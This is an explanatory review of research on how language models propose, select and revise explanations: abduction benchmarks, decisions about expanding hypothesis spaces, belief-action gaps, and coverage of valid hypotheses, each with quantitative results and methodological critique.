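In Li and colleagues' main example, the learner has seen 16 labels, and a threshold at 4 fits all of them except two at position 15. The exact probability is 71% for an interval and 21% for an exception. An interval that ends at 14 predicts a 0 at position 16, which the learner has not yet seen, while an exception at 15 predicts a 1.

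Suppose 30 predictions remain and position 16 comes next. The expected scores are −12.53 for waiting, −12.86 for patching, −13.32 for expanding and −15.62 for doing nothing, so the learner should wait. If the past evidence is the same but position 2 comes next, both explanations predict the same label. Waiting to see it would not help the learner choose between them, so the learner should expand at once. The best action also depends on the penalty for expanding. With position 16 next, the learner should expand if the penalty is 0.5 and patch if it is 16.

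The learner can also be fairly sure of an interval and still do better with a patch. A repeated odd label at a single position near the top is enough to make an interval more probable than an exception. But a patch already deals with that position, so expansion earns its higher price only at positions that the interval predicts and no patch covers. If there are n such positions and each costs the patched predictor g per step on average, expansion beats patching when

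n × g × H > (price of expansion) − (price of a patch).

With two odd positions and 20 predictions left, expansion is worth choosing over a patch if its penalty is up to about 4 nats larger. With five odd positions, that limit rises to about 11 nats. If the penalty for expansion is almost zero, the learner should expand before anything has gone wrong. At a penalty of 0.0125 per remaining prediction, the near-optimal policy expands in 98% of the noise episodes, usually at the first step. Expanding when the old rules are right is therefore not always a mistake.

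### Small networks learn the trade-off

Li and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on episodes from this environment. The networks had about five million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whereas current language models have billions. Some were trained only on utility, the score minus the prices paid, without being given the right action. The table gives each policy's average loss relative to a near-optimal reference policy across 120 combinations of prices and episode lengths.

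| Policy | Loss (nats per episode) |
|---|---|
| Small Transformer trained on utility alone | 0.09 |
| Counts of odd labels, with the best response to price and horizon | 0.24 |
| Threshold on structural evidence, retuned for each combination | 0.42 |
| One fixed threshold on structural evidence | 1.19 |
| Never patch or expand | 1.29 |

In this environment, the fixed threshold does hardly better than never revising, because it measures evidence well but ignores what expansion is worth. The policy that counts odd labels cannot check whether one interval explains them all, but it does much better because it takes the price and the horizon into account when deciding whether to expand.

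The reference policy has exact beliefs but plans only two steps ahead. In 12-step episodes, where Li and colleagues could compute the true optimum, the policy came within 0.015 nats of it. The Transformer trained on utility learned when to expand better than when to patch. In exception episodes, it patched without expanding 9% of the time, compared with 41% for the reference policy. At prices outside the training range, the networks' response to price fell to about half of what it should have been.

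### Language models predict one thing and decide another

Li and colleagues tested three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, which is built on Llama. The prompt described the game and the four actions with their prices, listed the observations, and ended with the cue "Decision:". They then read the probability the model gave to each of the four action words.

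The decisions barely depended on the observations. In four versions of OLMo 3 Instruct from successive training stages, the probability of expanding differed by at most one percentage point between the four sources of failure. Summarizing the failures, for example by stating that both labels at position 15 disagreed with the current predictor, made almost no difference.

To find out whether the models had missed the odd labels altogether, Li and colleagues replaced only the prompt's final cue, asking instead which label would appear at a given position. They looked only at cases in which the reference policy expands. For each of 13 models, the predictions had moved towards the interval rule in 53% to 65% of these cases. For ten of the models, "expand" was never the most probable action in these cases. The other three often expanded, but did so whether or not their predictions had moved.

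One version of the prompt comes close to the test for a missing hypothesis, which is to name the explanation while keeping the evidence fixed. This prompt described all four sources, including a block of positions with label 1, and gave their probabilities. It raised the probability that Qwen 3 8B, another open model, would expand from 1.5% to 71% on histories that contained only noise. With the same prompt, the model was no more likely to expand on interval histories than on matching threshold histories. The description made the model more likely to expand in general, without helping it distinguish when expansion was worthwhile.

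### κ, or how much of the right response a model makes

The predictions had moved, but that does not show that the models had thought of an interval. Li and colleagues tested this with pairs of histories, D and D′. The two fit every threshold rule equally well and contain the same number of odd labels. In D the odd labels lie where one interval would explain them, and in D′ they lie where no interval would. The measure κ (kappa) compares predictions at a position the learner has not yet seen, where a threshold and the interval disagree:

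κ = (model's log-odds after D − model's log-odds after D′) / (ideal log-odds after D − ideal log-odds after D′).

The log-odds are for the label that the interval predicts, and the ideal values come from a Bayesian predictor that knows how the environment works. If the ideal log-odds differ by 2 between the histories and a model's differ by 0.5, κ is 0.25. A learner that responds ideally has a κ of 1, and one with no interval rules has a κ of 0.

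With three odd positions, the language models had a κ between 0.09 and 0.43. If the models considered intervals but thought them very unlikely, their κ would start low and catch up as evidence accumulated, as it does for a Bayesian predictor with a low prior. Even a predictor that gives intervals a prior of 0.5% has a κ above 0.80 by the third odd position. Li and colleagues drew 126 curves of κ against the number of odd positions, and none followed the curve of any such predictor.

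They also looked at where along the row the predictions changed. A learner that includes interval rules changes its predictions above the interval's upper end but not well below it, which produces a step of about 1.1 in log-odds at that edge. A learner with only threshold rules can account for the odd labels only by shifting its estimate of the threshold, so its predictions also change well below the edge, and there is no step. The language models' predictions changed by 0.5 to 2.6 in log-odds well below the edge, and none showed a clear step, so their response looks like that of a learner with only threshold rules.

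The missing step is weaker evidence than the changes well below the edge, which are much larger than their uncertainty. When the prompt contained no example episodes, the 95% interval for the step in the OLMo 3 base model ran from −0.52 to 1.08, which nearly includes the ideal value. The models also only partly resemble a threshold learner, because their κ was positive and a threshold learner's κ is zero. Their responses followed two patterns, neither of which requires a rule of any kind. With example episodes in the prompt, the response shrank with distance from the odd labels. Without examples, it was about equally large everywhere in all but one model, as if the model had responded only to one label becoming more common.

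A low prior does explain late responses in the small Transformers. When Li and colleagues continued to train some of them without interval episodes, the prior implied by their predictions fell from 25% to about 4 in 100 million. These networks then took about seven steps longer to move to an interval, but did so no later than a Bayesian predictor with the new prior would. When interval episodes returned to the training data, the networks recovered within 600 training steps. So an agent that is slow to adopt a new kind of explanation may be reasoning correctly from a prior that its training made too small. Similar but much shorter training of two language models only halved the implied prior.

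### Reasoning helps with the price but not with the estimate

To decide whether to expand, an agent must estimate the gain and then compare it with the penalty for expanding. Li and colleagues separated these two steps by putting the estimate in the prompt. For the history with two odd labels at position 15, they stated an expected gain of 0.21 per round over continuing with the old predictor. Over the remaining 30 rounds, that comes to 6.3, which is more than the penalty of 4.

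All the models were more likely to expand when the stated gain was larger, but the price and the number of rounds had little effect on most of them. Li and colleagues measured price sensitivity on a scale where 0 means the price has no effect and 1 matches the reference policy. In 11 of the 13 models, it was between −0.28 and 0.22, and sensitivity to the number of rounds was about as low. The other two models, both versions of OLMo 3 Think, expanded almost every time.

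Three models then wrote out their reasoning before answering. Price sensitivity rose to 1.12 in Qwen 3 8B and to 0.99 and 0.85 in the two versions of OLMo 3 Think, and all three models' sensitivity to the number of rounds was between 0.74 and 1.24. About a thousand tokens of reasoning were enough for Qwen. Increasing model size helped less. Without reasoning, some OLMo models with 32 billion parameters weighed gain against price in roughly the right proportion, but both had only a weak effect on their decisions. When the price rose from 0.5 to 16, their probability of expanding fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, while the reference policy's fell from 77% to 7%.

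Reasoning had much less effect when the prompt gave only the history. Qwen 3 8B typically wrote about 14,000 tokens before it answered. It gave expansion a probability of 7.9% on interval histories, where the reference policy expanded in 53% of cases, and 3.5% on matching threshold histories, where the reference policy expanded in 2%. The price of expansion also had little effect on the model's probabilities.

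Qwen's written reasoning suggests why. The words "interval" and "block" appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, and the model described the odd labels as exceptions to a single boundary. The true rule was a missing hypothesis in the sense that the model almost never proposed it. But Li and colleagues turned reasoning off whenever they used the prompt that describes the block, so their results can't show whether Qwen failed because it didn't generate the idea of an interval or because it couldn't work out what one would be worth. Running that prompt with reasoning turned on would help separate these explanations.

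The conclusion about reasoning from the history alone is also based on this one model. The two versions of OLMo 3 Think did not finish within their 8,192-token limit, and when Li and colleagues cut them off, their answers mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the actions. The setting is also far simpler than a real investigation, where nobody tells the engineer how much a search will cost or how many more times the fault will matter.

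### A similar gap in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used another method to measure the gap between the information an agent has and how it acts. Their agent, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so no relevant fact was hidden.

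Small classifiers read the agent's position, and whether it had the key, from the model's internal activity. The agent's moves were used to estimate how much it valued each position. Given the belief read from the model, the belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the agent made. Across 3,194 decisions, the gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning made the moves more consistent with the belief, even though the belief that the classifiers could read became less precise, with its entropy (a measure of uncertainty) rising from 1.494 to 2.085. Similarly, reasoning helped Li and colleagues' models use a stated gain but not estimate one.

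Part of the narrowing may come from the method. Okcu and colleagues estimated the values separately before and after reasoning. On new positions, the estimates predicted 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. The more accurate estimates after reasoning could shrink the measured gap even if the model had not become more consistent.

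Their other results do not depend on these estimates. They made the model choose a move at many points during its reasoning, and its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. They also asked it factual questions about the grid. Only 14 of 682 changes of preferred move (2.1%) came with any answer going from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the model mostly changed its choice of move without changing what it reported about the grid. In three cases they describe, it correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and still walked into it.

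### Larger models

Li and colleagues did not test any frontier models. The closest tests on larger models concern related decisions, such as when to abandon a tool or change a plan, but the agent never spends resources to get a richer family of hypotheses.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked models factual questions about 19,663 situations in agent tasks and, separately, what the agent should do next. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, chose a correct action 88.4% of the time when it reasoned first. In 85% of its errors, it had answered all the factual questions about that situation correctly. This share is high partly because the model answered them all correctly in 94% of situations overall. It chose wrongly in about 10% of the situations where it had all the facts right and 30% of those where it had a fact wrong, so knowing the facts did help. In a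 simulated household, telling one fast model the next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it facts added at most 5. As with the stated gain, the model benefited most from an intermediate result that it could in principle have worked out from the history.

Agents also keep using tools that they judge useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that had silently stopped returning relevant text. The agents whose judgements they recorded called its results useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions instead of searching again. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer. When the prompt stated a price for each search, Haiku answered almost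 every question, whatever the evidence. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its stopping partly on the evidence without being prompted to. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models on coding tasks that an agent could not finish without outside help. They found that 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence to show that help was needed, but 33.5% still used up their whole budget.

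Reasoning does not always make a model respond to stated values, either. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, exams in which all the questions shared one token budget and each was worth a stated number of points. A question's points had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.11 with the effort spent on it, and the models mostly worked through the questions in order. The models in Li and colleagues' experiment only had to choose one action after reasoning, but those taking the exams had to keep weighing the points while they worked, which seems to be much harder for them.

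*SciΠvot* (2026) is the closest test to a real change of direction in research. It contains 248 decisions from 26 scientific projects in which a senior researcher had corrected an AI agent's plan. Models were shown the project record and asked to choose between the agent's plan and the correction. At medium reasoning effort, four of five frontier models did worse than chance, choosing the agent's plan more often than the correction. The best result at any effort setting was 63.5%, while researchers who were new to the projects chose the correction 73.4% of the time. The benchmark includes only decisions that an AI agent had already got wrong, so its results are weak evidence of how often models choose badly in general.

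## How is abduction tested in language models, and how do they score?

The first large test of abduction in language models came from Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019). *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* built a dataset called ART from the first and last sentences of about 20,000 everyday five-sentence stories. In its multiple-choice task, αNLI, a model reads both sentences and picks which of two possible events in between better explains the ending. In one example, Carl goes to a store desperate to find flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. The choices are that the cashier was rude or that the store had only corn tortillas. A rude cashier would be the likelier explanation for a random shopper, so the model has to consider what Carl came for to choose the corn tortillas. BERT, one of the best language models of the time, got 68.9% of the items right, compared with 91.4% for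 people. In 2025, Sood and colleagues measured 86.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, but warned that test items may have leaked into its training data. In 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 94.0% on a sample of 50 items, so the test can hardly distinguish between good models any more.

Even the early scores are hard to interpret. Crowd workers wrote the right explanations, and other workers changed up to five words in each to make wrong ones. Bhagavatula and colleagues then kept the pairs that were hard for BERT to tell apart, which lowered its accuracy from 88% to 68.9%. Much of the gap between BERT and humans therefore came from this filtering. A version of BERT that was given only the ending of each story still scored 66.6%, so the full version may have made little use of the beginning.

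### Choosing an explanation and writing one

Bhagavatula and colleagues also had models write the intervening event themselves. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* divides later tests the same way, into selection and generation. Its selection category includes judging whether a single explanation is plausible, and its generation category includes supplying a missing piece of a formal system, such as a fact that would make a statement provable.

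Salimi and colleagues ran 11 models on both kinds of test for the survey. Their clearest comparison uses DDXPlus, a collection of patient cases. GPT-5.4 included the right diagnosis in its top three in 98.7% of cases when it ranked a list of candidates, but in only 63.0% when it had to name three without a list.

This is the best evidence in the survey that models often fail to propose an explanation they could have recognised. But the difference of 36 points probably overstates how often the right disease was missing. Another language model graded the answers and was told to reject any diagnosis broader or narrower than the recorded one, and a model that never saw the list could not know how specific to be. A model is also more likely to be right by luck when it picks three diagnoses from a list than when it names three without one.

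On ART the difference was reversed, with GPT-5.4 choosing the right event in 87.2% of stories and writing a valid one in 94.0%. How hard generation looks depends a great deal on how many answers the grader accepts, and here the judge accepted any event that plausibly connected the beginning to the end. Models also did well on UNcommonsense, a set of stories with unlikely endings, where the judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanation to a crowd worker's 84% of the time.

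Scores also depend on how many answers the model has to give. In AbductionRules, the model must supply one missing fact that makes a statement provable, and GPT-5.4 did so in 99.6% of cases. In ProofWriter, it must list every fact that would be enough on its own, and GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right list in only 21.5% of cases. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but the second task is closer to what the engineer with the slow web service needed, because that engineer had no trouble finding one possible cause.

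The survey also compares abduction with deduction, which derives what must follow from given premises, and induction, which infers a general rule from cases. Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three earlier studies and found a median accuracy of 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The studies used models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, so the figures are out of date. The tasks were also not matched in difficulty or format. Some abductive tasks require the model to write its own explanation, while the deductive ones include RuleTaker, where the model only judges whether a statement follows. The low median for abduction may therefore partly reflect that writing an explanation is harder than judging a statement.

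### The same models on 27 datasets

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) brought 27 existing datasets into one framework and tested eight language models on 50 items from each. In 21 of the datasets, the model gets all the evidence at once. In one, the evidence arrives in a fixed order, and the model gives its best explanation after each piece. In the other five, the model chooses what to ask or which tool to run, and its choices determine what evidence it sees next.

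The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the datasets when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. In ART, the model chooses between two events. In MedCaseReasoning, it reads a clinical case report and writes a diagnosis. In VivaBench, it questions a simulated medical examiner before writing a diagnosis. In Cloud-OpsBench, it runs diagnostic tools on a failed cloud system and must name both the type of fault and the faulty component.

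| Model | ART (choose) | MedCaseReasoning (write) | VivaBench (ask, then write) | Cloud-OpsBench (investigate, then write) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88 | 62 | 52 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 54 | 58 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91 | 49 | 48 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 90 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82 | 25 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 71 | 23 | 28 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
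| Qwen 3.5 2B | 65 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Small models' scores drop far more than large models' when they have to write the explanation themselves. Four of the eight models are small enough to run on a local machine, and none was among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so averages over all eight are weak evidence of what the best models can do. The columns also differ in much more than format, because a cloud failure is harder to explain than an everyday event such as an evening on the couch, with or without a list of possible causes.

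Only two of the datasets, ART and e-CARE, allow a direct comparison of selection and generation, because the models did both tasks on each. The average score falls from 84.5% for selection to 38.2% for generation on ART, and from 82.8% to 47.5% on e-CARE, a set of everyday causes and effects. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one.

Guessing explains part of this fall. With two options, a model that knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses the rest gets k + (1 − k)/2 of them right. A score of 84.5% therefore corresponds to knowing about 69% of the answers. Correcting for guessing reduces the difference on ART from 46 points to 31, and on e-CARE from 35 points to 18.

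The grading probably accounts for much of the remaining error on ART. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each written explanation with a single reference and scored it 1 if it named the same cause and 0 otherwise. In one ART item, the narrator's wife has a public holiday, and the couple later spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The reference, which is the better of the two listed events, is that they spent the day cycling at a lake. An answer that they spent the day hiking would explain the evening just as well but score 0. In the earlier survey, where any plausible event counted, even the weakest model, with 3 billion parameters, wrote a valid explanation for 64.6% of the stories. Salimi and colleagues checked samples of gpt-oss-120b's grades by hand but did not systematically measure their accuracy.

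The e-CARE comparison is also flawed because the dataset's original generation task gives the model both the cause and the effect and asks it to explain why one leads to the other. A low score would not show that the model failed to think of the cause. Neither dataset gives good evidence that models fail to think of everyday explanations. The evidence is better in medicine, where a case usually has one recorded diagnosis and naming a different disease is a real error.

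### When the model has to ask for the evidence

AbductionBench also includes DDXPlus, but its version requires the model to question the patient before choosing from the listed diagnoses. Scores ranged from 18% to 44%. Gemma 4 E2B scored highest, while the much larger GPT-5.6 Luna got 32%. In the survey, GPT-5.4 was given all the findings and the list, and it ranked the right diagnosis first in 79.8% of DDXPlus cases. The models differ, but both tests listed the right disease, so a missing hypothesis cannot explain the low scores in AbductionBench. More likely, the models had too little evidence.

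Across the interactive datasets, a judge that knew the right answer considered the model's first question or action relevant in only 35% of runs. Those runs ended with a correct answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. Later questions were relevant less often. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the relevant share fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last step with enough runs to measure. As Salimi and colleagues point out, these results don't prove that bad questions cause wrong answers. A model that understands a case will ask better questions and diagnose it better, and the decline may partly reflect difficulty, since the longest runs tend to be the hardest cases.

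The set-up may also understate how well the models ask questions. Salimi and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning in all the interactive tasks, or set it to the minimum for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it can't be turned off. People who use a model to diagnose a patient or a failed server would normally leave reasoning on. In DDXPlus, a simple text search picked the reply from the patient's recorded answers, so a good question could get an irrelevant answer. In three other medical datasets, a small and fairly old model, GPT-4o mini, played the patient or the examiner. Each model attempted each case only once.

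### Written reasoning and long answers

On the 21 datasets that supply all the evidence at once, Salimi and colleagues compared direct answers with answers given after written step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helped most where the model had to work through a chain of premises. In NeuLR, a logic dataset where the model must find a missing fact, reasoning raised the scores of seven of the eight models. Qwen 3.5 4B rose from 13.3% to 68.0% on NeuLR and from 23.3% to 42.7% on MedCaseReasoning. On UNcommonsense, reasoning helped none of the models and lowered the scores of seven. The judge compared each explanation with a single reference, so the lower scores could mean that the explanations became worse or only less typical.

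The biggest changes may be overstated. Many of the Qwen models' runs with written reasoning were incomplete, especially for the smaller models, and Salimi and colleagues scored only the completed ones. If the models tended to leave harder items unfinished, the measured gains are too large. Gemma 4 E4B fell from 40.0% to 2.7% on a formal task that counts only exact matches, so a change in how it worded its answers could have caused some of the drop. Averaged over the datasets, written reasoning improved the scores of four of the eight models, by up to 10 points, and the largest loss was 1.5 points.

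Among answers with written reasoning, those with more steps were more often wrong. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time with two steps of reasoning and 53.1% with eight, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. The pattern was stronger on inputs of more than 2,000 tokens, where GPT-5.6 Luna scored 85.8% with three or four steps and 33.3% with eight. It scored 27.5% on these inputs when it answered without written reasoning.

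Hard items may cause models both to write more and to make more errors, so these results don't show that cutting the reasoning short would make the models more accurate. Splitting the results by input length does not rule this out, because a short puzzle can be hard. The models answered each item three times, so the existing data allow a fairer test, which is to compare one model's long and short attempts at the same item. If the long attempts were still worse, difficulty could not be the whole explanation. An experiment that limited the length of reasoning at random would be better still.

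The reasoning also shows that many wrong answers are not caused by a missing hypothesis. In one detective puzzle, a man dies in the fitting room of a department store, and the model has to choose the murderer from four customers. GPT-5.6 Luna noted that Justin Tanner entered the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04, and called him a likely suspect. It then chose a different customer, Ed Puckett, although Tanner was the murderer.

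### Four hundred attempts to name an attacker

AthenaBench, the one dataset with evidence in a fixed order, contains descriptions of cyberattackers, and the model has to name the group responsible. Salimi and colleagues divided each case into four to six instalments, starting with the group's profile and motives and moving on to its techniques and known incidents. The model named a group after each instalment, with all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers still in the prompt.

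In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and two went from correct to wrong. Based on the individual models' scores, about 326 runs began with a wrong answer, so the models corrected only about 2% of their initial mistakes. Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of its runs but never ended with the right group.

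A model that is right at first should keep its answer, but at most 72 of the 314 runs with an unchanging answer can have been right. In at least 242 runs, or about 60% of all runs, the model therefore gave the same wrong name from beginning to end.

Salimi and colleagues say the models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. That would be a failure to revise, but the results could have other causes. The later evidence may not have distinguished the groups, or the model may never have considered the right group. One could test this by giving all the evidence at once to a fresh copy of the model that has not yet named a group, much as Anthropic did with its records of the Claude incidents. If the fresh copy names the right group, the first copy's earlier answers held it back. If it makes the same mistake, the order of the evidence contributed little to the error. One could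 then name the right group and see whether the model recognises that it fits.

The set-up could also have discouraged revision. The models saw their earlier answers each time, which may have prompted them to be consistent, and their built-in reasoning was again off or at its minimum. The result is a good reason to repeat the test with stronger models that are allowed to reason, but weak evidence about how those models would behave.

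### What a multiple-choice test hides

A multiple-choice test always lists the right answer, so it supplies the missing hypothesis, as the colleague's question about a backup did for the engineer. The score measures how well a model picks the true explanation once someone else has thought of it, so a model can get Carl's story right even if it would never have thought of corn tortillas.

A model can even choose the right answer without rating it as plausible, if it can rule out the other one. In the story about the public holiday, the alternative to the bicycle ride was that the couple had no time to do anything. Gemma 4 31B rejected this because it contradicted the day off, leaving only the bicycle ride. When Salimi and colleagues let the models select more than one answer, so that they had to assess each option separately, accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points.

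AbductionBench includes Jev, a commercial decision system, for comparison. Jev returns a choice and a set of probabilities but cannot write an explanation. It scored 86.7% on ART, slightly below GPT-5.6 Luna's 88.0% when answering directly. On long detective stories it scored 36.0%, compared with 73.3% for the best language model, so it seems to be poor at combining many clues. Jev also has no way of proposing a hypothesis, which no multiple-choice score could show.

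A low score on a generation test is ambiguous too, because the model may never have thought of the right explanation, or may have considered it and rejected it. One could separate these cases by giving a model the same item twice, first asking it to explain the evidence in its own words and then asking it to choose from a list of explanations. If it fails the first time but reliably chooses correctly the second time, with no new evidence, it probably hadn't thought of the explanation. The list would need more than two options, since a guess between two is right half the time, and someone would have to check that the first answer was not a valid alternative. The published comparisons give average scores for each format, which cannot show whether models choose correctly on the same items they failed to explain.

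Other tests change what counts as a good answer. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and the HypoSpace benchmark evaluate the whole set of hypotheses a model generates. Some multiple-choice tests remove the right answer to check whether the model can detect that it is missing.

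## How many of the possible explanations does a model propose?

Evidence often fits more than one explanation, which philosophers call underdetermination. An engineer who sees only the graph of the noon slowdown and blames the database report has given a valid explanation, but we can't tell from this answer whether the engineer also thought of the backup. To measure what a reasoner overlooks, we need to compare all the explanations it can produce with a complete list, which nobody has for a slow web service.

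*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. In the first kind, a model gets the results of disturbing one variable at a time and proposes a causal graph, a set of arrows showing which variables affect which others. In the second, it gets a top view of blocks stacked on a grid and proposes a height for each stack. With three occupied squares and stacks of one to three blocks, there are 3³ = 27 valid answers. In the third, it gets data on which combinations of parents' traits produce a trait in the offspring and proposes a rule as a Boolean expression, built from operators such as AND, OR and NOT.

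### A causal graph with three variables

Causal graphs in HypoSpace have no loops, and disturbing a variable changes everything downstream of it and nothing else. Suppose someone disturbs A, and both B and C change. Five graphs fit this result:

1. A → B and A → C
2. A → B → C
3. A → C → B
4. A → B, A → C and B → C
5. A → B, A → C and C → B

If disturbing B then changes only C, graphs 2 and 4 remain. Disturbing C changes nothing else in either graph, so no experiment of this kind can show whether A also acts on C directly. That would take a different experiment, such as disturbing A while holding B fixed.

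After the first experiment, a model gets five proposals, one for each valid graph. Say it proposes graph 1, graph 2, graph 1 again, graph 4, and a graph whose only arrow runs from A to B. The last one is invalid because C would not have changed. Chen and colleagues score such a run in three ways:

- Validity is the share of proposals that fit the evidence, here 4/5, or 80%.
- Uniqueness is the share that differ from every earlier proposal. This is also 80%, since an invalid graph can still be new.
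- Recovery is the number of proposals that are both valid and new, divided by the number of valid hypotheses. Here it is 3/5, or 60%.

Recovery is the share of all valid explanations that the model proposes. This model would have received a perfect score on a test that asked for only one graph.

### Why more samples help slowly

Suppose a model draws N hypotheses independently, and proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h) each time. It misses h on every draw with probability (1 − p(h))^N. The expected number of different hypotheses it finds is therefore

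E = Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N].

Now let K favourites carry a total probability of α. Each favourite adds at most 1 to the sum, so together they add at most K. Any other hypothesis adds at most N × p(h), because the chance of drawing it at least once in N tries cannot exceed N times the chance of drawing it in one. The other hypotheses have a total probability of 1 − α, which gives

E ≤ K + N(1 − α).

If a problem has 100 valid hypotheses and a model puts 95% of its probability on 5 of them, 100 samples will produce at most 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10 different hypotheses on average. A sampler that gave every hypothesis the same probability would find about 63, since 100 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 63. If the other 95 hypotheses share the remaining 5% equally, the model needs about 4,300 samples to find 90 of the 100, compared with about 230 for the equal-probability sampler.

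A model will never propose a hypothesis that has zero probability, no matter how many samples are drawn. If 30 of the 100 hypotheses have zero probability, the model's coverage can't exceed 70%.

The bound assumes that each draw is independent. In the HypoSpace experiments, the prompt listed the model's earlier proposals, so the model could avoid repeating them and do better than the bound.

### Strong models cover small sets

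The table gives recovery as a percentage. The top five models reason before they answer, and Chen and colleagues ran only the best three on the larger sets.

| Model | Causal, 6 variables | Causal, 160 valid graphs | Blocks, 27 valid | Blocks, 125 valid | Boolean, easiest | Boolean, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 71.2 | 98.8 | 75.2 | 100.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 72.4 | 95.1 | 64.8 | 100.0 | 47.4 |
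| Grok 4 | 99.8 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 79.2 | 89.3 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | – | 85.2 | – | 82.9 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | – | 48.7 | – | 69.9 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | – | 14.3 | – | 38.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | – | 6.0 | – | 29.0 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the falling scores as mode collapse, in which a model keeps proposing the same few explanations, but that seems too strong for the best three models. On the two larger sets, picking uniformly at random with no memory of earlier picks would recover about 63% of the explanations, and five of these models' six results are higher. The models must have used the list of earlier proposals to avoid some repeats. Still, a simple program that went through the possibilities in order would have found them all.

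On those larger sets, every proposal was valid, so repeats account for the whole shortfall. On the hardest Boolean puzzles, the type of error varied by model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 made valid proposals at similar rates, 68% and 65%, but valid repeats made up about 54% of GPT-4o's proposals and 17% of GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely repeated a valid expression, and nearly all of its shortfall came from the 48% of its proposals that were invalid.

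The models were also more likely to propose simple hypotheses than complex ones. On the hardest Boolean puzzles, none of the seven found any valid expressions with four or five operators, although GPT-5 found 68% of those with up to three. In the six-variable causal puzzles, Claude Opus 4 found 71% of the valid graphs with up to three arrows and 36% of those with more.

Chen and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on one Boolean puzzle with a single observation and 40 valid expressions. GPT-4o found 9, wrote that it had covered the possibilities, and stopped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok 4 found 22 before each stopped on the grounds that it had enough.

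A model's score depends on what counts as a different hypothesis. HypoSpace merges expressions that differ only in order, grouping or repetition, but counts "x AND y" and "NOT (NOT x OR NOT y)" as two hypotheses, although they always give the same result. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 possible rules, and one observation eliminates half of them, so the 40 valid expressions make at most eight different sets of predictions. Two equivalent formulas might stand for different biological mechanisms, but a low score on these puzzles can also mean that a model failed to write the same rule in a more complicated way.

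Chen and colleagues then tried real data on six yeast genes. They recorded whether cells survived after researchers disabled one gene or a pair, and listed the Boolean hypotheses that fit. Each added pair could shrink the list, and one lethal pair shrank it the most. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every valid hypothesis, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 85.7%. The other three models recovered none, because none of their proposals fit the data. These results don't show the same collapse on real data, although Chen and colleagues present them that way. The percentages are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably seven valid hypotheses, of which the four better models recovered six or seven.

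### Asking for complicated hypotheses

On the hardest Boolean puzzles, neither more random sampling nor tripling the number of samples consistently raised recovery. With three times as many samples, recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra samples cannot remove hypotheses a model has already found, so the falls must come from differences between runs or in the set-up. These figures are too noisy to show how much extra samples help.

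Stratified decoding instead changes the request, asking the model for expressions with no operators, then exactly one, and so on up to the maximum. This raised overall recovery for four of the seven models, most of all for GPT-4o, from 5.1% to 14.1%. It lowered GPT-5's recovery from 38.5% to 30.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 25.6% to 6.4%, partly because the models had fewer attempts left for the simple expressions they were good at. Grok 4 went from recovering none of the complicated expressions to recovering 17.2%, so it was capable of finding some of them. Three other models reached 3.4%, which is consistent with one expression out of 29.

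Chen and colleagues divided the attempts between levels according to how many valid hypotheses each level contained. An engineer with an unexplained fault would not know those numbers, so the method might do worse in practice.

### Newer models repeat their solutions

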